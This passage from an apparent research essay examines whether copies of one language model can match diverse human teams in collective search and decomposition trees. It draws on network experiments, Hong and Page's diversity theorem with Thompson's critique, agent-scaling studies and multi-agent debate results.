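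Random exploration also works when agents start out identical. Rosenstock and colleagues examined a second model, by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in which eight agents choose the option that looks best, except that with probability ε they try the other one. One option always pays 0, while the other pays 1 on average but varies so much that it often looks worse. When ε was 0.05, the ring earned more than the fully connected group. When ε was 0.35, the fully connected group earned more. Agents that explored this much did not need a sparse network to keep trying both options, and they could use the extra information from more links.

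Both effects shrank when the better option was easier to recognise, as in Zollman's original model. Another drawback of the exploration is that an agent with an ε of 0.35 takes the option it considers worse about a third of the time. But the method doesn't require agents to differ in what they know or how they think. An experimenter could make copies of one model explore this way by drawing a random number outside the model and telling each copy which option to test.

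### When a team needs different methods

In the models so far, members need to differ only in their starting points, beliefs or random draws. The best-known result that needs members with different methods comes from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which argues that a team chosen at random from a varied pool can do better than a team of the pool's best individual performers.

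*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* describes a model in which a team of agents takes turns searching for a solution. One agent searches until it is stuck, another tries to improve on the solution it reached, and the team stops when no agent can find a better one. Agents can differ in how they represent the possible solutions and in how they search through them.

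The row of eight positions shows why this can work. Ann tests adjacent positions, Ben tests positions four steps away, and both begin on the 10. Alone, Ann gets stuck at the 80 and Ben at the 20. Pairing either one with an identical copy would not get them any further. If Ann and Ben take turns, Ann reaches the 80, and Ben steps from there to the 100.

In *Making the Difference*, Page calls this superadditivity and distinguishes it from a portfolio effect. The sixteen searchers with independent starts benefit from a portfolio effect, because they make more attempts and only one has to succeed. Ann and Ben show superadditivity, because together they get from the 10 to a solution that neither could have reached from there alone. Copies can get a portfolio effect by starting from different points, but superadditivity in this sense needs members who do different things from the same point.

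Hong and Page also give a theorem. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a critical article by a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, sets out its terms. There is a finite set of solutions X, and a function V gives each solution a value, with a single best solution x*. An agent is a function φ that takes a starting solution x and returns the solution where the agent stops. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

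- An agent never makes a solution worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and running it again from where it stopped changes nothing, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- For every agent, there is at least one starting point from which it fails to reach a solution as good as x*.
- For every solution other than x*, at least one agent in the pool moves away from it.
- One agent has a higher average result than any other, taken over all starting points.

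Hong and Page conclude that if a pool meets these conditions and every agent in it has some chance of being drawn, then there are numbers N and N₁, with N at least as large as N₁, for which a group of N₁ agents drawn at random will outperform a group of the N₁ best agents out of N drawn at random. Such numbers exist with probability one if the series of draws is long enough.

### Thompson's objections

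Thompson argues that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample has four solutions worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. Some agents move back and forth between the two solutions worth 2. This satisfies the condition that some agent always moves, but no agent gets from there to the solution worth 3. The theorem also needs the assumption that no two solutions have the same value, so that every move is an improvement.

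Thompson shows why the corrected theorem is trivial by imagining a pool of six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick all six agents, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together reach x*. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly pick the best agent at least fifty times, so the best fifty are all copies of that agent. By assumption, fifty copies do no better than one, which sometimes fails to reach x*. The random fifty win because they include every agent in the pool. Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, since an employer cannot choose fifty people from six applicants.

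This is a strong objection to applying the theorem to hiring and university admissions. But an unlimited supply of exact duplicates, which makes the theorem unrealistic for people, is ordinary for a language model. Someone who calls the best available model fifty times has assembled something close to the team of the best fifty. If the copies search in the same way from the same starting point with no randomness, extra copies add nothing.

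The theorem's result depends on an assumption about how copies work together, which Thompson criticises as artificial because it rules out an intelligent division of work. In Hong and Page's model, each copy of an agent starts from the solution where the previous copy stopped and returns it unchanged. In a decomposition tree, copies can work on different sub-questions, so the theorem applies much better to replication, where several copies receive the same question, than to division.

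Thompson also criticises a computer simulation in the same article, in which each agent is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. The agents move around a circle of 2,000 positions with random values, testing the positions their steps reach. Ten agents drawn at random from the 6,840 possible ones outperformed the best ten. The theorem cannot explain this result, because there are usually positions from which no agent in the pool can reach a better one. Thompson attributes the random team's success to randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than to diversity.

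She tested this by building teams with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's own measure. All of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams. But the measure compares two lists place by place, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. A team of ten can therefore have the highest possible diversity score with only ten different step lengths across all its lists.

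The number of different step lengths gives a better explanation. In the example teams that Thompson lists, the ten best agents have ten different step lengths, and the ten random agents have nineteen. A team gets stuck at a position only when none of its steps leads to a higher value. If values are random, a position beats the m others that the team can reach from it with probability 1 / (m + 1). The best ten should therefore get stuck at about 182 of the 2,000 positions (2,000 / 11), and the random ten at about 100. Ten copies of a single agent have only three step lengths and should get stuck at about 500. On this account, the random team succeeds because it has more step lengths, and drawing agents at random is a convenient way to collect them.

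This answers the objection about randomness but does not establish the general claim that diversity beats ability. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports a replication of Hong and Page's models, finds them inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. It concludes that diversity may sometimes win, but that the models are not reliable evidence of when. For copies, it is enough to make the narrower claim that if all of a team's members get stuck in the same places, adding another member of the same kind will not get the team unstuck.

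### What each finding requires

The table shows which differences the main findings need and whether copies would have them. "By default" means the copies receive the same instructions and question, with nothing added to make them differ. Random draws count as present only when the temperature is above zero.

| Finding | Difference it needs | Do copies have it by default? | Could an experimenter supply it? |
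|---|---|---|---|
| Slow networks find better solutions when members copy the best one they see (Lazer and Friedman; Brackbill and Centola) | Starting point, with some help from random draws | Random draws only | Yes, by giving each copy its own starting solution |
| Fast networks do better when members conform (Barkoczi and Galesic) | Starting point, with some help from random draws | Random draws only | Yes, in the same way, if the copies do conform |
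| More links help when members collaborate (Akçakır and colleagues) | Method, in the form of different skills | No | Perhaps, with different tools or instructions |
| Clusters collect fewer duplicate facts (*Facts and Figuring*) | Information | Not at first, but it can develop if the copies' searches diverge | Yes, by giving copies different sources or searches |
| Sparse networks protect a good option from early bad results (Zollman) | Prior belief and independent results | Independent results only if each copy gathers its own evidence | Results yes, beliefs uncertain |
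| Strong beliefs protect a good option in a dense network (Zollman) | Prior beliefs that are strong and favour different options | No | Uncertain |
| Random exploration makes more links useful (Kummerfeld and Zollman) | Random draws | Yes, though perhaps too little | Yes, by choosing at random which option each copy tests |
| A mixed team outperforms copies of its best member (Hong and Page) | Method | No | Yes with different models, uncertain with one model |

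## How does a tree of model calls differ from the networks in those experiments?

A decomposition tree is also a network, with one member for each call and a link between each call and the one that made it. But those links carry far less information than the links in the experiments. This limits which human findings could apply to a tree, whether its members are people or copies of a model.

### Who sees what

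Players in the map game keep receiving information. In He and colleagues' version, each player has 14 results of its own and 42 from its three neighbours by the last round. After each of the first 14 rounds, a report of one player's choice and payoff travels in each direction along each of the 24 links, for a total of 672 reports.

A tree in which each call splits its question in two, until eight calls at the bottom answer directly, has 15 calls (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) and 14 links. In the simplest version, each link carries one question down and one answer up, for 28 messages in all. Each call at the bottom receives its sub-question, answers it and ends. It never receives the other seven sub-questions or their answers.

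Another difference is that a report in the map game includes a payoff, so a player knows exactly how good a neighbour's choice was. In a tree of model calls, an answer to "What are the risks of this design?" has no score, so the parent (the call that sent the question) has to judge it. A parent with little knowledge of the subject may choose a confident answer over a better one. It can have another copy judge, but may be no better at telling a good judge from a bad one. Lazer and Friedman's result depends on their agents always knowing which neighbour was ahead.

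Players in the map game also often imitate each other. In data from 29 sessions of Mason and Watts's experiment, He and colleagues found that 54 per cent of people's choices after the first round were within three units of a neighbour's previous choice. Siblings in a tree, meaning copies with the same parent, never see each other's work, so they cannot converge by copying. If ten siblings give the same list of risks, either the list is right, or they share a tendency to produce it, or the wording of the question led them to it.

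The disadvantage is that a good idea can reach a sibling only through the parent. Suppose the copy working on the cost of a transit line finds that one design needs a tunnel under a river. The copy working on risks should have this information, but it will get it only if the first copy reports the tunnel and the parent then mentions it in the question about risks. That can't happen if the parent sent out both questions at once.

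Christiano and colleagues' procedure avoids this by asking the sub-questions in sequence. This makes the siblings less independent, because the parent may pass on the first copy's opinions along with its facts. Details also have further to travel in a deeper tree. For a detail to get from one end of the bottom row of the 15-call tree to the other, six copies must each pass it on. If each does so four times in five, the detail arrives about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶).

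The human experiment closest to a tree of model calls is probably the part of Bernstein, Shore and Lazer's study in which people never saw each other's routes. Their routes were poor on average, but a parent call that can recognise the best answer needs only one good one. However, sibling calls are copies of one model rather than different people, so they may all return the same route when given the same question.

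### What average path length leaves out

It is tempting to place a tree on the same scale as the networks in the map game. Each link in a tree separates the calls into two sets, and every route from one set to the other crosses that link. A link with a calls on one side therefore adds a(15 − a) to the total of the distances between pairs. For the 15-call tree, the total is

8 × (1 × 14) + 4 × (3 × 12) + 2 × (7 × 8) = 368

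The path lengths between the tree's 15 calls add up to 368 across 105 pairs, an average of about 3.50. The averages for the eight networks in the map game range from 2.20 to 3.87, so the tree is near the inefficient end. We might expect it to preserve variety and do well on rugged problems if Lazer and Friedman's findings apply, but to do badly if Mason and Watts's do.

Neither prediction is safe, because average path length assumes that members keep exchanging results in both directions. A discovery in the map game can cross one link per round, so fifteen rounds give it time to influence every player. If a tree runs only once and the parents send out all their sub-questions together, findings travel only upwards. The two calls on the second level can inform one call each, the four on the third level two each, and the eight at the bottom three each:

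2 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 34

Findings can get from one call to another in only 16 per cent of the 210 ordered pairs of calls. The other pairs have no route, so the average distance across all pairs is infinite.

In a flatter tree, where the top call sends out fourteen sub-questions at once, the average path length falls to 196 / 105, or about 1.87. That is shorter than in any of the eight networks, but the fourteen sibling calls still receive no information from one another.

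The human findings also depend on conditions that a tree may not meet. Barkoczi and Galesic's result depends on how members choose whom to copy, and sibling calls copy no one. The benefit of a central member in *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* requires two-way links, and did not appear in the one-way core-periphery networks typical of digital communication. Some agent systems come closer to the two-way case by letting a parent question its sub-calls over several rounds, but the siblings still get information about each other only through the parent.

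### Division and replication

A parent can give several copies different sub-questions (division), as when one copy estimates the cost of a transit line and another lists its risks. It can also give them all the same question (replication), as when ten copies list the risks. Many trees do both.

Dividing a task gives each copy different information, because each receives a different question and perhaps different documents. It can also give the copies different starting points for a search, but it does not change their prior beliefs or methods.

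A parent can also reduce duplicate searches, as clustering did in *Facts and Figuring*, by giving each copy a separate area to search. How well this works depends on the instructions. In working systems, vague instructions have led copies to repeat each other's searches and leave gaps.

Splitting up a question can be very useful when it has obvious parts. Anthropic tested a research system in which one model, Claude Opus 4, gave sub-questions to copies of another, Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's own test, this system did 90.2 per cent better than Claude Opus 4 alone. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system split up the task and found the answers, while the single model searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

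Finding one company's board takes no more imagination than finding another's. Anthropic says such systems succeed mainly because they process enough text to solve the problem. The result therefore supports dividing a task to get through more work, but it offers little evidence about variety.

Replicated copies can differ only in their random draws and in whatever those draws lead them to find. These differences are enough to catch some errors. If each copy independently makes a random slip in one calculation out of ten, at least two of three copies will slip on the same calculation only 2.8 per cent of the time. But if the model's weights encode a wrong figure for what tunnels cost, all three copies may use it, and their agreement will make it look more reliable.

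### Choosing how to split the question

Perhaps a tree does not need to explore at all, because it can keep splitting a question until every part is easy. An easy question has no lower peaks to get stuck on. If this is right, the similarity of the copies hardly matters, because any competent copy will answer the small questions correctly.

The argument works for questions whose parts are already given, such as who sits on the board of each company on a list. For other questions, a call has to choose the parts, and some choices are much better than others. Christiano and colleagues split the transit question into usefulness, cost and risk. Another planner might split it by period, into construction, the first ten years and the decades after. Suppose employers are likely to leave the city centre in twenty years, which would leave the new line half empty. A copy that estimates usefulness from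 today's journeys will miss this, and a copy that looks for accidents and delays may miss it too. A copy asked about the later decades would be more likely to think of it.

Even a small question can be split in many ways. Ten considerations can be sorted into three groups in 9,330 ways. Most of these make little sense, but finding a good one can itself be a rugged problem. Suppose the cost of tunnelling and the risk of flooding depend on each other, and they are together in the wrong group. Moving either one alone separates them and makes the split worse, while moving both makes it better. A search that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will never reach the better split.

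A poor split at the top also limits what the calls below it can achieve. If the top call has a 20 per cent chance of leaving out a part that matters, extra copies at the bottom can make the answers to the chosen parts more reliable, but they cannot bring the overall failure rate below 20 per cent, because none of them is given the missing part. If three copies each propose a split and the top call covers every part that any of them mentions, the chance of missing that part falls to 0.8 per cent (0.2³) when their omissions are independent, but stays at 20 per cent when all three propose the same split.

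The top call can delegate the choice of how to split the question by asking several copies how they would do it. It can also pass the whole question to several teams and let them try different approaches and criticise each other's work. Defenders of HCH have suggested arrangements like this, modelled on scientific communities. But every team receives the same question, so this is replication, and it works only if the teams actually take different approaches. Asking more copies which approaches to try passes the same problem down another level.

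Much therefore depends on how similarly copies split a question. The map game gives some indirect evidence that they split it alike, since nearly all the copies that weren't told to choose at random made the same first choice. But a question in words gives copies much more to reason about than a blank map, which has only its shape.

The most direct evidence suggests the opposite. *GlobalRAG* (2025) presents a method of training a model to plan its answers to questions that require several facts. In one test, a small model trained this way answered each of 125 questions five times with the same settings. The researchers counted the distinct plans, meaning the series of steps and sub-questions, that led to correct answers, and found that the model split the same question in several workable ways.

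This shows that copies can split a question in different ways, but not how often they do so or how much the splits differ. Two plans might contain the same parts in a different order. The model had also received special training in planning, and the questions needed a few facts rather than an original approach. *GlobalRAG* claims only that the plans vary, not that the model explores the possible plans thoroughly. The copies' shared training makes it plausible that they split difficult questions alike, but nobody can yet say so with much confidence.

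### What copies gain by being alike

Using copies of one model also has advantages. Copies have little reason to hide mistakes or hold back information, because they don't have the office politics that Christiano and colleagues mention. They also share a vocabulary, so a parent can word a sub-question in the way it would understand best itself, and a copy should read it similarly.

People who discuss HCH disagree about how much difference this would make. One side draws on economic theories of why organisations are inefficient. These theories mostly assume that members have different interests, and without that assumption most of the inefficiency they predict disappears. HCH would remove the conflict of interest and add unlimited free labour, so it is not obvious why we should be able to learn much about it from the failures of human organisations.

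Critics reply that groups with a common goal still find coordination difficult. Start-ups of about twenty people can have many coordination problems even when everyone wants the company to succeed. In one shared house early in the Covid pandemic, the residents spent hours each week negotiating over which activities were safe. They saved most of that time by agreeing that each person would estimate the risk of their own activities and pay the house accordingly. From the payments, residents could see how much a risk would affect the others, which is hard to work out from one's own point of view. The payments weren't needed to prevent cheating, because the residents trusted each other to be honest.

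The critics seem right that shared goals do not remove this kind of problem, and dividing a task is likely to create it. Once a parent gives one copy the facts about cost and another the facts about risk, neither knows what the other would need to hear. A shared vocabulary does not solve this either. Two copies with the same context may understand the word "cost" in the same way, but the parent may know that the question concerns the city's budget, while the copy that receives it assumes that passengers' fares count as well. A person from another department might ask, "Cost to whom?", but a copy that tends to find the same readings natural as the parent does may not think to ask.

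Defenders of HCH argue that the tree could spend 99 per cent of its effort on checking, criticism and repeated attempts, which no real organisation could sustain. This would catch many misunderstandings, and it is probably the best reply to comparisons with real bureaucracies. But someone has to decide what to check. If the top call fails to detect that a question is missing, watching the tree at work will not necessarily reveal the gap, and extra checkers made from the same model may miss it too.

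### A controlled comparison of agent systems

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much the arrangement of copies matters on practical tasks. The 2026 revision of their study covers 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement. It uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all weaker than the best models now available. An agent here is a model that works in steps and can use tools, such as a search engine. Every arrangement had the same tools and task instructions. Kim and colleagues compared five:

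- Single: one agent does the whole task.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- Centralised: a coordinator divides the task among three agents, checks their work and combines it, over as many as five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents discuss the task over three rounds.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also communicate with each other.

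The centralised arrangement is close to a tree with one level of sub-calls. The independent arrangement has no coordinator to divide the work or choose between the results, so it is a weak form of replication. A parent that could pick the best answer might do much better.

The table shows the average success rate of single agents and the change relative to that rate in the independent and centralised arrangements.

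| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Office tasks, such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Finding information across many web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

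Financial analysis gained the most because it divides well into separate tasks. In one example, one agent looked at regulation and news, another at company filings, and a third at the effects on the business, and the coordinator combined the results. The single agent had to do all of this in sequence and covered less.

The losses in Minecraft show that splitting a task badly can hurt performance. To make one kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks in the right pattern and made the wall, which took three steps. In the centralised group, the coordinator told one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to make the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the supplies, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. Each part was easy, as the argument against exploration requires, but the coordinator should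 not have split the task at all.

Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread. Their headline figures are 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones, against 1 for a single agent. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced as they worked, and not how often the groups failed. The groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Average success rates in the study were 46.6 per cent for single agents, 46.3 per cent for centralised groups and 37.0 per cent for independent ones. On those averages, centralised groups failed almost exactly as often as single agents, and independent groups about 1.18 times as often.

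A coordinator does seem to help with some kinds of error, such as when an agent leaves out something that it or others had already established. The rate of these omissions was between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent for single agents, 24.1 per cent for independent agents and 8.3 per cent for centralised ones. A parent that sees all the answers can detect when one ignores another, which the siblings cannot do.

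Siblings can talk to each other in the hybrid arrangement, but in these tests they gained little overall from seeing each other's work. The average success rate was 45.2 per cent, slightly below the centralised rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hybrid runs took 44.3 turns on average, against 27.7 for centralised ones, and misunderstandings and clashes between agents rose from 1.8 to 12.4 per cent. Siblings did somewhat better with contact in Minecraft, but they still performed 39.1 per cent worse than a single agent, compared with 50.3 per cent worse without contact.

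Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistics support it less strongly than that suggests. Because their results come from only six sets of tasks, they ran a stricter test that allows for results within a set being related. In that test, a single agent's success was still associated with the success of every arrangement, but the term for whether extra agents help less when a single agent does well was not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The idea is reasonable, since a good agent leaves less room for improvement, but 45 per cent should not be treated as a general threshold.

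The study's averages are less certain for two other reasons. The software and command-line tests used 20 tasks each, so each individual result has a margin of about 20 percentage points either way. Kim and colleagues also report giving every arrangement the same budget of text, but single agents had 67.7 successes for a given amount of text and centralised groups had 21.5, at almost the same success rate. The groups apparently used about three times as much text. If so, some of the gain in financial analysis may come from extra work, as in Anthropic's system.

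The groups were also small. Most had three working agents, and the largest test used nine. One of the two models in that test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, performed best with seven agents and worse with more. Kim and colleagues estimate that a group of ten would need about 157 turns, compared with about 7 for one agent, because the number of turns grows faster than the group. They fitted one curve to all the arrangements, including those in which every agent talks to every other. The estimate may therefore be too high for a tree that runs once, where each additional copy adds only one question and one answer.

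The main limit of this evidence on likeness is that nearly every group consisted of copies of one model. The exceptions were 13 trials on the web task. Centralised groups that mixed models did worse than groups of only the stronger model, by 12.6 percentage points on average, while mixed decentralised groups did 2 points better. But 12 of the 13 trials combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so the groups differed in ability as well as in variety. In the one trial that crossed companies, a Google model coordinated identical copies of an OpenAI model, and the group succeeded 17 per cent of the time.

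## What happens when copies of one model replace the human participants?

The map game is the most direct evidence so far, because people and copies of one model have both played it on the same eight networks. Other researchers have varied who sees whose work in groups of models that combine items in a computer game, debate the answers to test questions or revise a shared draft. Most of these groups also run on a single model, but in some of them each copy has its own role, so they are weaker evidence about copies that are alike.

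### Sixteen copies search a map

He and colleagues built 60 maps, 20 at each of three levels of difficulty. The easiest maps had a single peak, while the middle ones had three lower peaks besides the highest and the hardest had eight. Each kind of player played every map once on each of the eight networks, which makes 480 games per kind. The researchers told each of the sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b that it was one player in a network and should maximise the sum of its own payoffs, but gave no advice about the first move.

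In those games, 7,677 of the copies' 7,680 first choices were the exact centre of the map. The centre is a reasonable first choice for someone playing alone, because the peak could be anywhere and no other point is closer to it on average. But for a group it wastes most of the first round, because sixteen players learn the value of one point when they could have learned the values of sixteen.

After this start, the network made little difference. He and colleagues found that a group's average payoff over the whole game fell by 0.41 points for each additional link in its network's average path length, after adjusting for map difficulty. A decline that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

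They then reran all the games with a sentence added to the first-round instructions telling each copy to choose its first point uniformly at random. The average payoff rose by 9.44 points. The slope steepened to −1.37 (p = 0.003), so groups with shorter paths now earned more, as in Mason and Watts's experiment with people.

The starting points affected payoffs more than the network did. Average path length differs by 1.67 between the most and least efficient of the eight networks, so a slope of 1.37 points per unit of path length implies a gap of about 2.3 points. The random start made about four times as much difference. By the final round, path length no longer had a detectable effect on payoffs, but the copies with a random start still scored 6.53 points higher.

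The common start probably weakened the network effect, but we can't tell by how much. The evidence that the extra sentence produced the effect is weaker than the two p-values suggest, because He and colleagues do not report a test of the difference between the slopes. If each game counts separately, a 95 per cent interval for the default copies' slope runs from about −2.0 to 1.2, which includes −1.37. Averaging over the twenty maps of each difficulty removes much of the noise and narrows the interval to about −1.1 to 0.3, which just excludes −1.37.

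The network could plausibly have less effect among copies of one model if they all start in the same place. Such copies spend the first few rounds spreading out, and until then their neighbours provide little new information. Those early rounds are when the network matters most.

### Identical programs with different starts

He and colleagues also had two conventional search programs play the game. Both use Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to all the results a player has seen, including its neighbours'. The model gives every point on the map an expected payoff μ and an uncertainty σ. One program chooses the point with the highest value of

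μ + κσ

where κ controls how strongly it favours points it knows little about. The other chooses the point with the greatest expected improvement on the best payoff so far. Each player begins at its own random point.

All sixteen players in these groups ran the same program, so their methods were as alike as those of the language model's copies. They still earned more in networks with shorter paths. This fits the earlier simulations, in which the network mattered even when members used the same method, as long as they had different starting points.

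| Players | Slope of payoff against path length | Choices close to a neighbour's last choice | Average distance apart in the last round | Correlation between copying and payoff | Games in which someone found at least 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies, default instructions | −0.41 (p = 0.62) | 77% | 2–3 | 0.25 | 25–54% |
| Model copies, random first choice | −1.37 (p = 0.003) | 86% | 2–3 | 0.42 | 62–76% |
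| Program using μ + κσ | −0.99 (p = 0.026) | 74% | 2–3 | 0.87–0.90 | 91–99% |
| Program using expected improvement | −1.26 (p = 0.005) | 75% | 2–3 | 0.87–0.90 | 91–99% |
| People | −4.65 (p = 0.010) | 54% | 10 | 0.69 | Not comparable |

The ranges in the last column mostly reflect the difficulty of the maps. The two programs did better than the model copies at every level, which shows that a group of identical searchers can do very well on this task. But He and colleagues chose the programs because they suit smooth numerical maps, and they could not list the risks of a transit line.

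The human slope looks much steeper than the others, but the people played on different maps, which are no longer publicly available, so only its direction is comparable. The slope is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the p-value rose to 0.082 when He and colleagues averaged the 232 human games into one result for each network.

Lazer and Friedman's simulation predicts that long paths should become an advantage as problems get more rugged. But in the map game, the effect of path length did not change detectably with the difficulty of the map for either version of the model or for either program (p > 0.40 in every case). This may be because players can jump to any point on the map, so they get stuck less easily than Lazer and Friedman's agents.

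### How the copies used their neighbours' results

The copies followed their neighbours more than people did. Among people, 54 per cent of choices were within three units of a neighbour's last choice, compared with 77 per cent among the default copies and 86 per cent among copies with a random start. People began about 43 units apart on average and were still 10 apart in the last round. The copies ended 2 or 3 units apart however they had begun.

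This helps to explain why path length affected the total payoff but not the final one. Within a few rounds, most of the copies were searching the same area, and after that a report from any neighbour added little. People stayed spread out for longer, so the speed at which reports travelled mattered for longer.

How often a player imitated others was also less correlated with its earnings among the default model copies (0.25) than among people (0.69). He et al. conclude that the model tends to imitate its neighbours' positions rather than respond to how well they are doing.

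That may be right, but the measure does not isolate the choice of whom to follow. A player that stays on the best peak beside a neighbour counts as copying in every round. The two search programs nearly always find that peak and are set to stay on it, so they almost automatically score high on both copying and payoff. Default copies count as copying in the second round if they merely stay near the centre. A cleaner test would show one copy several neighbours with different payoffs and record which one it follows. Whom a copy follows matters because the direction of the network effect in Barkoczi and Galesic's simulation depended on whether agents followed the best member or the majority.

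It is also uncertain why the copies start in the middle of the grid. He and colleagues suggest that the model does not take into account where the other players will begin, but they acknowledge that it may simply be biased towards the middle of a grid. Each copy could have used its own number in the network to pick a different area from the others, and a model that reasoned harder might do this. But reasoning alone would not be enough if it led all sixteen copies to the same unusual point.

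He and colleagues tested one model with one set of instructions and one level of reasoning effort. All the players moved at the same time, and the task had two dimensions and fifteen rounds. A longer game would give more weight to the period after the copies had converged, so it would probably shrink the network effect further. The central start in particular could be specific to gpt-oss-120b.

### Six copies combine items

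An older experiment used a task in which discoveries build on one another. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) had six copies of GPT-3.5 turbo play Little Alchemy 2, a computer game with 720 items. Players try to make new items by combining two existing ones. For example, fire and water give steam. Each copy began with air, earth, fire and water and had 200 attempts. The copies had identical weights, instructions and starting items, so the first differences between them had to come from random sampling at a temperature of 1.0. Their histories could then diverge.

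After every attempt, each copy saw which combinations its neighbours had tried and which had worked. In some groups, all six copies saw each other's attempts. Others began as three pairs, and copies visited another pair from time to time for 50 steps. The paired arrangement resembles the one that worked best for people in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

This arrangement can help in the game because some items need two separate lines of discovery. Making wool, for example, takes scissors from one line and sheep from another. A group that follows only whichever line produces something first may take much longer to get the other ingredient.

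Nisioti and colleagues report in their summary that groups with changing pairs did better than fully connected groups. According to their results section, the difference appeared only when the researchers made copying perfect, so that any item one copy of the model made went straight into the inventories of all its neighbours. When the copies had to read about a successful combination and repeat it themselves, the two kinds of group performed the same.

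Left to themselves, the copies were slow to use each other's discoveries. As the game went on, they fell further behind on items they could have made by copying a neighbour. Copies in fully connected groups took longer to catch up than copies in pairs. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that the fully connected groups had more items to copy, and that the longer lists of other players' attempts may have made the task harder. An extra link can make a language model worse at reading its messages because each link adds text to the prompt, whereas in most of the simulations with simple agents an extra link never has this effect.

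This is modest evidence that the human finding carries over. Each result is an average of ten runs with a model that is now very old. Playing alone, GPT-3.5 turbo made about as many items as a program that combined them at random. Groups of these random programs also did better when the pairs changed. Because the researchers made copying automatic, the advantage may have come mostly from the structure of the game rather than from how the model made its choices.

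The two experiments seem to conflict on whether copies of a model imitate each other too much or too little. In the map game, a player can imitate another by repeating a pair of coordinates, while in Little Alchemy 2 it must pick a useful combination out of a long list and already hold both ingredients. The models also differ in age and ability. These results therefore don't justify assuming one rate of imitation for language models in general.

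### Choosing what to pass on

More recent work on the same game suggests that the pattern of links may matter less than what is sent along them. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of ten players over 150 steps in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*. They used a language model to write and improve programs that determine, at every step, which results to send to which player. Unlike a fixed network, these programs can take into account what each player already has. For example, a program might send a recipe only to players who hold one of its ingredients and lack the result, or tell players who hold both ingredients that a combination has already failed.

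Groups using the best program discovered 37 per cent more items than groups using the best of the standard arrangements, which included fixed pairs, a random network and pairs with visits. Colas and colleagues then repeated the runs of the most successful programs with the same senders, receivers, timing and number of messages, but with randomly chosen contents. The average number of items fell from 88 to 67, about the same as for players who did not communicate, so the pattern of links did not help without the right contents.

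Most of the players in this study were simple simulated agents that followed one rule, with small random differences in how they valued the items. Colas and colleagues also tried the finished programs on groups of players that all used Gemini 3.0 Flash, a language model from Google. In these groups, the programs beat the standard arrangements by 16 per cent, although nobody had designed them for Gemini players.

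This is encouraging for decomposition trees, where a parent decides what each sub-call receives. A parent that sends information about the tunnel to the copy working on risks, and leaves out fifty details about ticket machines, does much the same job as these programs. But the programs could read every player's full inventory and history, while a parent has only its sub-calls' reports and must work out which details matter.

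### Who reads whose answer in a debate

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question separately, read some of the others' answers and then answer again. After a few rounds, the majority answer is taken as the final one. Each copy can see the others' reasoning but receives no score indicating which copy is right.

*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested how many of the other answers each copy should read. In the main experiments, all six debaters were copies of the same model. The fully connected network has an average path length of 1. When each copy reads only two others, the group forms a ring with an average path length of 1.8. Every network started from the same first-round answers, so any difference between networks had to come from the debate.

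The table shows their results with GPT-3.5 on two sets of mathematics problems and how much less text the copies had to read.

| Other answers each copy reads | Correct on algebra problems | Correct on school word problems | Less text to read (algebra, word problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.0% | 84.5% | – |
| 4 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 14.6%, 12.7% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 29.2%, 29.1% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 41.5%, 43.6% |

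Accuracy rises and falls with no clear pattern as the links disappear. Each set had 100 questions, so a difference of two percentage points is two questions. Removing links clearly saves text, but the results do not show that any of these networks makes copies more accurate. All the debates beat a majority vote without discussion, which scored 60 per cent on the algebra and 80 per cent on the word problems.

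Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why copies can read so few of each other's answers without losing accuracy. First, copies with fewer links take longer to agree, and once they all agree they hardly ever change their answer. Fewer links therefore give the debate more rounds in which it can change the result, much as long paths do in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. Second, reading more answers helps when most of them are right but hurts when most are wrong. They demonstrated this on three questions by showing one copy different mixtures of right and wrong answers.

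Conforming agents in Barkoczi and Galesic's simulation never switch to a worse solution, but a copy in a debate cannot check the payoff, so a wrong majority can persuade it to abandon a right answer. The advantage of conformity in the simulation's efficient networks may therefore not apply to debates between copies.

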